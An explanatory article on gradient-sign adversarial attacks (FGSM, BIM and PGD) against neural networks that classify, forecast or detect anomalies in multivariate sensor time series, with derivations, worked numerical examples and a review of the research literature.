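# Gradient-sign attacks on multivariate time series: FGSM, BIM, PGD and PGD with random restarts on sensor data

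## Sensor data, the models that read it, and what an attack on them is

A gradient-sign attack makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output by adding a small, calculated disturbance to its input. Researchers devised these attacks for image classifiers between 2014 and 2017, and have since applied them to models that take data from several sensors at once, such as those that recognise movement from a phone or forecast a house's electricity use. The main attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), projected gradient descent (PGD), and PGD run from several random starting points (restarted PGD). Each attack calculates whether raising a reading would increase or decrease the model's error, then moves the reading in the direction that increases it.

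### Series, channels and windows

A sensor that takes readings at regular intervals produces a time series. Several sensors recording together, or several axes of one sensor, produce a multivariate time series, in which the readings of each measured variable form a channel. A series with $D$ channels and $T$ time steps is a matrix with $D$ rows and $T$ columns, where $x_{d,t}$ is the reading of channel $d$ at step $t$.

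For the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), 30 volunteers wore a phone at the waist while walking, climbing stairs, descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. The phone's accelerometer measured linear acceleration along three axes and its gyroscope measured angular velocity around three, 50 times a second. The makers of the data set cut the recordings into blocks of 2.56 seconds, which comes to 128 readings per channel. One block is then a matrix of 6 rows and 128 columns, 768 numbers in all:

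| Channel | Unit | Step 1 | Step 2 | … | Step 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer, x axis | g | $x_{1,1}$ | $x_{1,2}$ | … | $x_{1,128}$ |
| Accelerometer, y axis | g | $x_{2,1}$ | $x_{2,2}$ | … | $x_{2,128}$ |
| Accelerometer, z axis | g | $x_{3,1}$ | $x_{3,2}$ | … | $x_{3,128}$ |
| Gyroscope, x axis | rad/s | $x_{4,1}$ | $x_{4,2}$ | … | $x_{4,128}$ |
| Gyroscope, y axis | rad/s | $x_{5,1}$ | $x_{5,2}$ | … | $x_{5,128}$ |
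| Gyroscope, z axis | rad/s | $x_{6,1}$ | $x_{6,2}$ | … | $x_{6,128}$ |

The units come from the notes that accompany the recordings, *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones Dataset* by Reyes-Ortiz, Anguita and colleagues. One g is the acceleration due to Earth's gravity.

A block of consecutive readings like this, with all channels together, is a window, and the models discussed here take one window at a time as input. Windows usually overlap. In the phone data, each window shares half its readings with the next, so a new one begins every 64 steps. Forecasting studies often slide the window by a single step. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) gives the number of pairs of window and target as $N = T - L - H + 1$, for a recording of $T$ steps, windows of $L$ steps and a forecast of the next $H$ steps. A thousand hourly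 readings with $L = 14$ and $H = 1$ give 986 pairs, and a reading from the middle of the recording appears in 14 windows.

Because channels differ in scale, practitioners usually standardise each one before training. They subtract the channel's mean $\mu_d$ and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_d$, both computed from the training data:

$$x_{d,t} \leftarrow \frac{x_{d,t} - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}.$$

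In standardised units, every channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data. A value of 2 means two standard deviations above that channel's average, whether the sensor measures in g or volts.

### What the models do

A classifier assigns each window to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the six activities in the phone data. It outputs a probability for every class. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for a single window is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class.

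A forecaster outputs future values instead of a class. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, use seven channels of household electricity data, including voltage and current, to predict the next value of one of them, the global active power. The usual loss for forecasting is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

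An anomaly detector decides whether a window looks normal. Many detectors learn to reconstruct or predict normal data, use the size of their error as a score, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An attacker may try to lower the score to hide a fault, or raise it to cause false alarms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), notes in its taxonomy of attacks that anomaly detection needs very low rates of both missed anomalies and false alarms.

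### The gradient with respect to the input

Training and attacking both use the gradient of the loss, but with respect to different variables. Training holds the data fixed and changes the weights $\theta$, the model's adjustable internal numbers, to lower the loss. An attack holds the trained weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), a paper on financial time series, notes that training subtracts the gradient from the weights, while the attack adds a step along the gradient to the series.

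The input gradient, written $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, has the same shape as the window. For the phone data it is a matrix of 6 rows and 128 columns, with one slope for each reading. If the slope for the gyroscope's y axis at step 40 is 2, then raising that one reading by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. If the slope is negative, the attacker raises the loss by lowering the reading. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, produces the whole matrix in one backward pass through the model.

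### The attacker's problem

Let $f_\theta$ be the trained model, $x$ a window, $y$ the correct output and $\delta$ the perturbation, a matrix of numbers that the attacker adds to the window. With a budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any single reading, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_{d,t}| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } d \text{ and } t.$$

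Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, build their account around this maximisation and treat FGSM and PGD as two attempts to solve it. Neither solves it exactly for a neural network, because the loss is not concave in $\delta$ and can have many peaks within the budget. The loss an attack reaches is therefore only a lower bound on the maximum loss, so a model that withstands a weak attack may still fail under a stronger one with the same budget.

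Older papers often state the problem the other way round, asking for the smallest perturbation that changes the output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) defined it this way for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, and Mode and Hoque used the same definition for time series. But the attacks those two time-series papers ran, FGSM and BIM, fix $\epsilon$ in advance and do as much damage as they can within it. Their results therefore measure damage at a chosen $\epsilon$ and don't show how small a perturbation would have been enough.

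The constraint in the formula is a bound on the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is the size of its largest entry. The main alternative is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_{d,t} |\delta_{d,t}|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{d,t} \delta_{d,t}^2}.$$

If an attacker moves all 768 readings of a phone window by 0.1, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.1 and the L2 norm is about 2.77. Moving a single reading by 2.77 gives the same L2 norm but an L-infinity norm nearly 28 times as large. An L-infinity budget therefore rules out large spikes but doesn't limit how many readings change. Su and colleagues describe the L-infinity norm as the most common choice, and the gradient-sign attacks were designed for it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also covers attacks under the L0 measure,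 which counts the changed entries regardless of how far each moved.

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 to 1. The digits became hard to read, but the model still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none correctly when they added perturbations computed to cause errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

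### What attackers know and what they want

An attack is white-box if the attacker can compute the gradients of the model under test. NIST's definition requires more, namely full knowledge of the system, including its training data. NIST also gives the main reason for studying such attacks, which is that they test a model against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs. NIST places grey-box attackers between the two, such as one who knows the architecture but not the weights.

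An attacker without access to the target model's gradients can still use a gradient-sign method through a transfer attack. The attacker trains or obtains another model, called the surrogate, computes the perturbation on it, and applies that perturbation to the target's input. The success rate depends heavily on the pair of models. Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial images of digits across six small classifiers, and the share that fooled a model other than the one they were made on ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

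Attacks can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack, like the maximisation above, aims for any wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong output $y^*$, puts it in place of $y$, and minimises the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, targeted the class that the model rated least likely, because untargeted attacks on a data set with many similar classes tended to produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Forecasters have no classes, so a target may be a direction instead. *INTARG* (2026), in its review of earlier work, mentions attacks that make a forecaster predict too high or too low.

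### How a window differs from an image

The notation above is the same as for images, but sensor data differ from images in three ways. A standardised sensor reading has no fixed minimum or maximum, whereas a pixel has a fixed range, commonly 0 to 255. The rows of a sensor window can hold different units, such as g, radians per second, volts or degrees, whereas pixels all measure brightness on one scale. Neighbouring windows also share readings, whereas test images are separate. Su and colleagues object that an attack that treats each window alone can therefore assign several different perturbations to the same reading.

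### From images to sensor data

According to NIST, attacks on simple classifiers such as spam filters go back to at least 2004. Szegedy and colleagues attacked deep networks in a paper that first appeared in December 2013, using a general-purpose optimiser that took a lot of computation. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the optimiser with a single step along the sign of the input gradient, which is FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues got BIM by repeating smaller versions of that step, and showed that many of their adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. Mądry and colleagues then started the iteration from random points inside the perturbation budget and argued that the resulting attack, PGD, was about as strong as any that relies on gradients alone.

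Ismail Fawaz and colleagues could find only one attack on time-series classification from before 2019, against a nearest-neighbour method on a single simulated data set. They ran FGSM and BIM against a deep network on 85 univariate data sets (one channel each) and lowered its accuracy on nearly all of them. In September 2020 Mode and Hoque applied the same two attacks to multivariate forecasting, and both raised the forecasting error.

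The first attack on multivariate classification came some months earlier, in Harford, Karim and Darabi's *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020). It trains a second neural network, a generator, to turn a clean window into an adversarial one. The generator receives the window and the input gradient for the class the attacker wants. Its training loss penalises distance from the original window and outputs for which the classifier does not rank that class first. Once trained, the generator produces each adversarial window in a single forward pass. Unlike a gradient-sign attack, this method has no sign step and no fixed $\epsilon$.

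They attacked a convolutional network and a nearest-neighbour classifier on 18 data sets with 2 to 28 channels. The nearest-neighbour classifier stretches and compresses the time axis to find the most similar training series, a procedure that has no usable gradient. For that classifier, and for all black-box attacks, they trained a "student" network to imitate the target and used it as the surrogate. On every data set, at least one form of attack produced adversarial windows. Across all 18, the white-box attack on the convolutional network succeeded 3,018 times and the black-box attack on the same network succeeded 245 times.

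That gap overstates the value of gradient access. The white-box perturbations were larger on 16 of the 18 data sets, measured by mean squared difference from the original, so the two attacks did not operate under equal limits. The counts also depended on the target class. On the atrial fibrillation data, changing that class raised the white-box count on the convolutional network from 1 to 13. Without a common limit on perturbation size, these figures cannot be compared with FGSM or PGD results at a stated $\epsilon$.

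Researchers still develop trained generators alongside the older methods. *GENADA* (2026), which targets time-series classifiers, uses FGSM and its iterative form as baselines. Time-series attacks are still usually adapted from attacks on images. *Fre-CW* (2025), a targeted attack on forecasters, traces most attack designs in its field to work on images, and *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) describes time-series attacks as still an emerging area compared with image attacks.

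## The fast gradient sign method on a window of sensor readings

FGSM computes the input gradient once and moves every reading by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This would be the best possible attack within that budget if the loss were linear around the clean window. A neural network's loss is only approximately linear there, which causes most of the method's weaknesses.

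### Why the sign of the gradient

Let $g_{d,t}$ be the slope of the loss with respect to channel $d$ at step $t$. For a small perturbation, the loss is roughly its clean value plus each slope times the change in that reading:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \approx \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_{d,t} g_{d,t}\,\delta_{d,t}.$$

The clean loss doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only needs to make the sum as large as possible. Each term in it involves a single reading, and the L-infinity bound limits each reading separately. The attacker can therefore choose every $\delta_{d,t}$ on its own. With $|\delta_{d,t}| \le \epsilon$, a term can't exceed $\epsilon|g_{d,t}|$, and it reaches that value when the reading moves by $+\epsilon$ for a positive slope and $-\epsilon$ for a negative one. This gives

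$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted gain} = \epsilon \sum_{d,t} |g_{d,t}|.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by this linearisation. Su and colleagues give the same rule for a forecasting window with several variables, including the case where the slope is exactly zero and the reading does not change.

For logistic regression, no perturbation within the budget raises the loss more than the FGSM perturbation, because the loss depends on a weighted sum of the inputs and always rises as that sum moves away from the correct class. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

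### A worked example

Take a window with two channels and three time steps, and a budget of 0.1 in standardised units. Suppose backpropagation gives the slopes in this table:

| Reading | Slope | Change made by FGSM | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, step 1 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.080 |
| Channel 1, step 2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.030 |
| Channel 1, step 3 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.010 |
| Channel 2, step 1 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.005 |
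| Channel 2, step 2 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.040 |
| Channel 2, step 3 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.060 |

The absolute slopes add up to 2.25, so the predicted gain is $0.1 \times 2.25 = 0.225$. If a classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.60, a rise of 0.225 in the cross-entropy multiplies that probability by $e^{-0.225}$, or about 0.80, which lowers it to 0.48. With only two classes, the wrong class now has a probability of 0.52, so the classifier picks it.

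A perturbation proportional to the gradient gains less than FGSM under this budget. Scaling the gradient so that its largest entry falls from 0.8 to 0.1 leaves a gain of only 0.158. Under an L2 bound, the gradient direction gains more. The FGSM perturbation has an L2 norm of about 0.245, and a perturbation of the same norm proportional to the gradient gains 0.275, though it changes two readings by more than 0.1. Random changes of $\pm 0.1$ gain nothing on average, because each is as likely to go against the gradient as with it.

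### How the gain grows with the window

The predicted gain is a sum over all $D \times T$ readings, so tiny slopes can add up to a large effect. A window of 9 channels by 128 steps has 1,152 readings. If the mean absolute slope is 0.005, the gain at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is $0.1 \times 1152 \times 0.005 = 0.576$. The mean absolute slope is 75 times smaller than in the worked example, yet the gain is more than twice as large. A gain of this size would cut the probability of the correct class from 0.60 to about 0.34.

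Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for linear models, where the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$ if the $n$ inputs' weights have average magnitude $m$. The growth is proportional to the number of readings only if the average slope stays the same as the window gets larger, and in neural networks it may not. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures with their initial random weights, the sum of absolute slopes grows as the square root of the input's size. By that rule, making a window four times as long doubles the gain instead of quadrupling it. Training can change the slopes, and the proof does not cover trained networks.

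Experiments on time series also suggest that longer windows are easier to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that networks trained on short series were harder to fool. Their data set with the shortest series, at 24 steps, was the second hardest to attack with both FGSM and BIM. Length wasn't the only factor, because three simulated data sets were also among the six hardest.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked large forecasting models pretrained on data from many fields. Lengthening the input from 128 to 512 time steps, with half of them open to attack, increased the forecasting error under PGD more than sevenfold. That is faster than either growth rule predicts, but PGD takes many gradient steps and can increase the error by more than the linear estimate, so the result supports the trend but does not establish its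 rate.

### What the sign discards

In the worked example, FGSM moves the first readings of channels 1 and 2 by the same amount, although the slope for channel 2 is one sixteenth as large. If a classifier relies on the accelerometer and barely uses one gyroscope axis, FGSM still shifts all 128 readings on that axis by $\epsilon$. A slope of 0.000001 moves a reading by the full $\epsilon$, and a slope of −0.000001 moves it just as far in the opposite direction.

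Under an L-infinity bound, these nearly useless changes don't reduce how much the attacker can change the other readings. They matter if someone might notice the tampering, or if the attacker can reach only some of the readings. Zhang and colleagues ranked the readings in each input by the size of their slopes and found that those nearest the forecast period usually had the largest. When they allowed changes to only part of the input, they therefore perturbed the last steps by default. Su and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues that starts from an FGSM-style perturbation, masks time steps to see which matter most to the forecast, and restores the rest to their clean values.

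*INTARG* applies FGSM or an iterative attack only at time steps selected by the width of the forecaster's prediction interval. The paper reports up to 2.42 times the baseline error while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps, but it measures error only at the attacked steps, so the figure doesn't show the damage to the forecasts as a whole.

Taking the sign also removes the gradient's overall scale, so multiplying the loss by any positive number leaves the FGSM perturbation unchanged. This helps against a very confident classifier, whose cross-entropy loss has tiny gradients. FGSM still takes a full-sized step unless the gradients are so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

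### The loss for each task

For a classifier, the attacker normally uses the cross-entropy loss from training. Raising this loss lowers the probability of the correct class, but the prediction changes only if another class becomes more probable. For example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.70 in the correct class's probability raises the loss a lot but causes no error.

For a forecaster, the usual choices are the squared error and the absolute error. When the model predicts a single number $\hat{y}$, FGSM gives the same perturbation with either. The gradients are

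$$\nabla_x (\hat{y}-y)^2 = 2(\hat{y}-y)\,\nabla_x \hat{y}, \qquad \nabla_x |\hat{y}-y| = \operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}-y)\,\nabla_x \hat{y},$$

and they differ only by a positive factor. Both push the forecast further from the outcome on the side where it already lies. The direction can therefore vary from one window to the next. In the household data of Mode and Hoque, whose networks predict one value, FGSM lowered a convolutional network's forecast from 2.10 to 1.36 kW at one hour and raised it from 4.51 to 5.24 kW at another.

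Squared error and absolute error can give gradients of opposite sign when the model predicts several future steps. Squared error gives the most weight to the steps where the clean forecast is worst, while absolute error weights all steps equally. Suppose a forecast is too high by 1.0 at one step and by 0.1 at the next, and raising one reading changes the two forecasts at rates of 0.1 and −0.5. With squared error, the weighted slopes sum to $1.0 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so FGSM raises the reading. With absolute error, they sum to $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$, so FGSM lowers the reading.

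An anomaly detector usually has no labels to attack, so the attacker targets its error or score directly. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, attacked three detectors for multivariate data in this way. One monitored a satellite for the Korean Aerospace Research Institute by predicting the next readings and comparing them with the actual ones. FGSM raised its prediction error on all ten of the satellite's subsystems and kept the error above the alarm threshold. An attack that maximises error therefore causes false alarms. To hide a real fault, the attacker has to reverse the sign of the perturbation to lower the score.

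When a detector scores a window by its reconstruction error, the perturbation changes both the reconstruction and the readings that the detector compares it with. If $R(x)$ is the reconstruction, the score after the attack is $\|x+\delta-R(x+\delta)\|^2$. An attacker who keeps the clean window as the reference instead computes the gradient of $\|x-R(x+\delta)\|^2$. For a detector that always outputs the training average, that gradient is zero, although the real score depends on every reading.

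### Targeted and directional attacks

The targeted form of FGSM steps down the gradient of the loss for the desired output $y^*$:

$$\delta = -\epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y^*)\big).$$

A single step is much less reliable for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, used both on classifiers that identify bearing faults from vibration. Against one convolutional network, untargeted FGSM succeeded on 97.5% of signals and targeted FGSM on 15.85%, with equal perturbation energy relative to the signal. The targeted attack had to produce a particular class, while any of nine wrong classes counted as success for the untargeted attack.

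Forecasters allow a wider range of goals. An attacker who only wants the forecast to be too high or too low can drop the error and use the forecast itself as the objective:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\lambda\,\nabla_x \hat{y}\big), \qquad \lambda = +1 \text{ to raise the forecast}, \ -1 \text{ to lower it}.$$

This formula does not use a label. Su and colleagues describe a version by Jiao and colleagues in which a separate classifier sets $\lambda$ for each window. For a forecast of several steps, the attacker can use the sum of the predicted values.

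A more exact target is a whole sequence of future values. Zhang and colleagues built these targets from the model's clean forecast by scaling it, flipping it, adding a steady drift or shifting only some of its time steps. They found that attacks on the forecast's overall shape worked better than attacks on a short stretch of it. They used PGD, but the same loss works for FGSM.

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, add an intermediate goal, which they call semi-targeted. The attacker maximises the error while keeping the forecast between a lower and an upper bound, for example to keep it believable. Their loss is the forecasting error minus 1,000 times a penalty for leaving that range. This loss suits an iterative attack such as the PGD they used, but not FGSM. If the clean forecast lies inside the bounds, the penalty and its gradient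 are zero, so the bounds don't affect FGSM's single step, which can carry the forecast far past them.

### True labels, predicted labels and the zero gradient

The attacker must also decide what to use as the correct output $y$. With a classifier, the options are the true class and the class the model predicts for the clean window. If the model classifies the window correctly, these are the same and so is the perturbation. If it doesn't, an attack that uses the predicted class pushes the model away from its mistake and may correct it. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues generated their attacks without the test labels.

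One reason to compute the FGSM step from the predicted class rather than the true class is to avoid label leaking in adversarial training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an image classifier on FGSM images and found that it then classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. They called this label leaking and explained that a single step computed from the true class leaves a simple pattern that the model learns to use to identify the class. They recommended using the model's most likely class instead.

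An attack on a forecaster takes place before the true value has occurred. A researcher testing a model on old data has that value, but a real attacker usually doesn't. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes the same problem for regression in general. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) assumes that the attacker has the training data and maximises the squared error against the true response. It also assumes that the perturbation hasn't changed that response.

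The obvious substitute is the model's own forecast for the clean window, but this breaks FGSM. The loss becomes the squared distance between the new forecast and the old one, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta \big(f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_\theta(x)\big)^2 = 2\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_\theta(x)\big)\,\nabla_\delta f_\theta(x+\delta).$$

At $\delta = 0$ the two forecasts are equal, so every slope is zero. Since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the clean window. BIM starts from the same point and stays there however many steps it takes. The model may then look perfectly robust, even though the attack has not changed any readings. Using absolute error doesn't help, because it has a kink at this point and common software such as PyTorch sets the slope there to zero.

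A random start, as in PGD, solves the problem. Suppose the random changes raise the forecast by 0.02. The gradient is then 0.04 times the slopes of the forecast, and taking the sign turns even these small values into full-sized steps that raise the forecast further. If they had lowered the forecast, the attack would have lowered it further. Zhang and colleagues use the clean forecast as the label in their untargeted attacks, so their PGD must start away from the clean window. Heinrich and colleagues found in early tests that a random start made no significant difference, but they used the true values as labels, which normally give a nonzero gradient at the clean window. For FGSM, the directional objective is a simple alternative because it needs neither a label nor a random start.

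Classifiers can have the same problem. Cross-entropy against the most likely class usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean input, because the model rarely gives that class a probability of exactly 1. But Kurakin and colleagues also suggest comparing the full set of predicted probabilities before and after the perturbation. That difference is smallest when the input is unchanged, so its gradient there is zero. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) uses this kind of comparison to train models, and finds its perturbations from the curvature of the difference instead of its gradient.

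Published formulas don't always make clear which label to use. Mode and Hoque's text refers to the correct label, but their formula uses the symbol they defined as the model's prediction. Taken literally, with squared error, the formula would give a gradient of zero and leave the data unchanged. Their attacks did raise the error, so their code presumably used the measured outcome. The label may instead have come from a separate run of the model. Rounding differences between two runs can make the gradient slightly different from zero, and taking its sign then produces a full-sized perturbation.

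### Why one large step can overshoot

FGSM uses the slope of the loss at the clean window, but the slope can change before the step ends. Suppose that moving one reading by $\delta$ changes the loss by $0.8\delta - 5\delta^2$. The initial slope is 0.8, so FGSM raises the reading. The loss peaks at $\delta = 0.08$ and then falls. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the step raises the loss by 0.03, less than half the 0.08 predicted from the initial slope. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the step lowers the loss by 0.04, even though a smaller step would have raised it.

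Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by finding the stretches over which a network's output is exactly linear. Clean inputs and their FGSM versions lay in different linear regions, and the networks were significantly more nonlinear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This counts against the linear explanation and makes $\epsilon \sum |g_{d,t}|$ a poor estimate of how much a large step actually increases the loss. The success of FGSM shows that the initial direction can still be harmful.

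Kurakin and colleagues' results on images show the effect of overshooting. They attacked a normally trained classifier with a single sign step towards its least likely class. On pixels from 0 to 255, its accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 27.2% at both $\epsilon = 4$ and $\epsilon = 8$, then rose to 29.5% at $\epsilon = 16$. The best possible attack can't get weaker as $\epsilon$ grows, because a larger $\epsilon$ allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. When they took many small steps towards the same class, recomputing the gradient each time, accuracy at $\epsilon = 16$ fell to 0.7%.

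## Repeating the step: the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent

BIM replaces FGSM's single step of size $\epsilon$ with $K$ smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient before each one. PGD runs the same iteration but starts from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the clean window instead of from the clean window itself. Both follow the loss more closely than FGSM does, because the gradient tends to change less over a short step.

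### The basic iterative method

Let $\delta^{(k)}$ be the perturbation after $k$ steps. BIM works as follows:

1. Start at the clean window, with $\delta^{(0)} = 0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current window, $x + \delta^{(k)}$.
3. Raise every reading with a positive slope by $\alpha$ and lower every reading with a negative slope by $\alpha$.
4. If a reading is now more than $\epsilon$ from its clean value, move it back to the nearest allowed value (clipping).
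5. Repeat from point 2 until $K$ steps are complete.

In one line, this is

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

BIM always clips relative to the clean reading, not the previous step, so the total change stays within $\epsilon$ however many steps the attack takes. With $K = 1$ and $\alpha = \epsilon$, BIM is equivalent to FGSM.

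Repeating a smaller step helps with the single reading that FGSM overshot, where the loss changed by $0.8\delta - 5\delta^2$ and peaked at $\delta = 0.08$. BIM with $\alpha = 0.03$ takes $\delta$ to 0.03, 0.06 and then 0.09. The slope at 0.09 is negative, so the next step returns to 0.06, and $\delta$ then alternates between the two values. Both raise the loss by at least 0.030, close to the maximum possible rise of 0.032.

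BIM uses the same linear approximation of the model as FGSM, but only over a distance of $\alpha$ at a time. Mode and Hoque incorrectly write that BIM doesn't rely on an approximation of the model.

### Four steps on a small window

The six-reading window used to illustrate FGSM had fixed slopes. In a neural network, changing one reading usually alters the slopes of others. Suppose that raising the first reading of channel 1 by some amount lowers the slope of that channel's third reading by twice that amount, and vice versa. The change in the loss is then the earlier linear sum minus $2\,\delta_{1,1}\,\delta_{1,3}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.03$, BIM produces these perturbations:

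| Reading | Initial slope | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, step 1 | 0.8 | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Channel 1, step 2 | −0.3 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Channel 1, step 3 | 0.1 | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Channel 2, step 1 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Channel 2, step 2 | 0.4 | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
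| Channel 2, step 3 | −0.6 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Rise in loss | | 0.066 | 0.128 | 0.191 | 0.215 | 0.205 |

The third reading of channel 1 starts with a slope of 0.1. After two steps the first reading has risen by 0.06, which changes the third reading's slope to $0.1 - 0.12 = -0.02$. BIM therefore reverses direction on the third reading, which is back at its clean value after four steps. FGSM moves the third reading to +0.10 and raises the loss less than BIM does.

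Four more steps would move the reading to −0.10 and bring the total rise in the loss to 0.225. So a reading that stops short of the bound may have settled near a peak in the loss, like the single reading above, or the attack may have run too few steps to move it further.

### In what sense BIM stays closer to the original

BIM and FGSM have the same $\epsilon$, and in the table the largest change is 0.10 for both, so their L-infinity distances from the clean window are equal. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues nevertheless state that BIM produces examples "closer to the original samples" than FGSM does, and Mode and Hoque repeat the claim. In the table, BIM is closer in L2 distance, at 0.224 compared with 0.245 for FGSM, because FGSM moves all six readings to the bound and BIM moves only five. After eight steps of BIM, the L2 distances would be equal too.

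*GENADA* confirms that iterative attacks leave some perturbation values between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. It trains a network to imitate BIM perturbations, and gives that network a smooth output because one that outputs only $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ can't reproduce these intermediate values.

The settings can make the difference larger. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, attacked models that estimate how long an aircraft engine can run before it fails. They set $\alpha = \epsilon / K$, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 100 steps of 0.003, so a reading reaches the bound only if its slope keeps the same sign at all 100 steps. If the sign is positive at 70 steps and negative at 30, the reading ends $40 \times 0.003 = 0.12$ above its original value. In their plot of one sensor, the BIM series lies closer to the clean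 series than the FGSM series does.

BIM does more damage than FGSM because it recomputes the gradient at each step. Mode and Hoque also argue that BIM is more likely to fool the network because its perturbations are closer to the original, but a smaller change is not more harmful in itself. The smaller changes are a side effect, though they may still help an attacker escape notice. A check on the average size of the changes could miss BIM where it would catch FGSM, but a check on the largest change would treat them alike whenever BIM changes at least one reading by the full bound.

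### Projection

Clipping is a simple case of projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Let $z$ be the perturbation just after a step, before any correction. The attacker looks for the allowed $\delta$ with the smallest squared distance to it, $\sum_{d,t} (\delta_{d,t} - z_{d,t})^2$. An L-infinity budget limits each reading separately, so each term of the sum can be made as small as possible on its own. If $z_{d,t}$ lies within the budget, the best choice is to leave it alone. Otherwise the best choice is the nearer bound:

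$$\delta_{d,t} = \min\big(\epsilon,\ \max(-\epsilon,\ z_{d,t})\big).$$

An L2 budget limits all the readings together. If the perturbation is too large, the nearest allowed point lies on the straight line back to the clean window, so projection shrinks every entry by the same factor:

$$\delta = z \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|z\|_2}\right).$$

A perturbation that changes two readings by 0.12 and 0.05 has an L2 norm of 0.13. Projection onto an L-infinity budget of 0.1 reduces the changes to 0.10 and 0.05, while projection onto an L2 budget of 0.1 reduces them to about 0.092 and 0.038. In a sensor window, a large change in one channel therefore forces smaller changes in all the others under an L2 budget, but not under an L-infinity budget.

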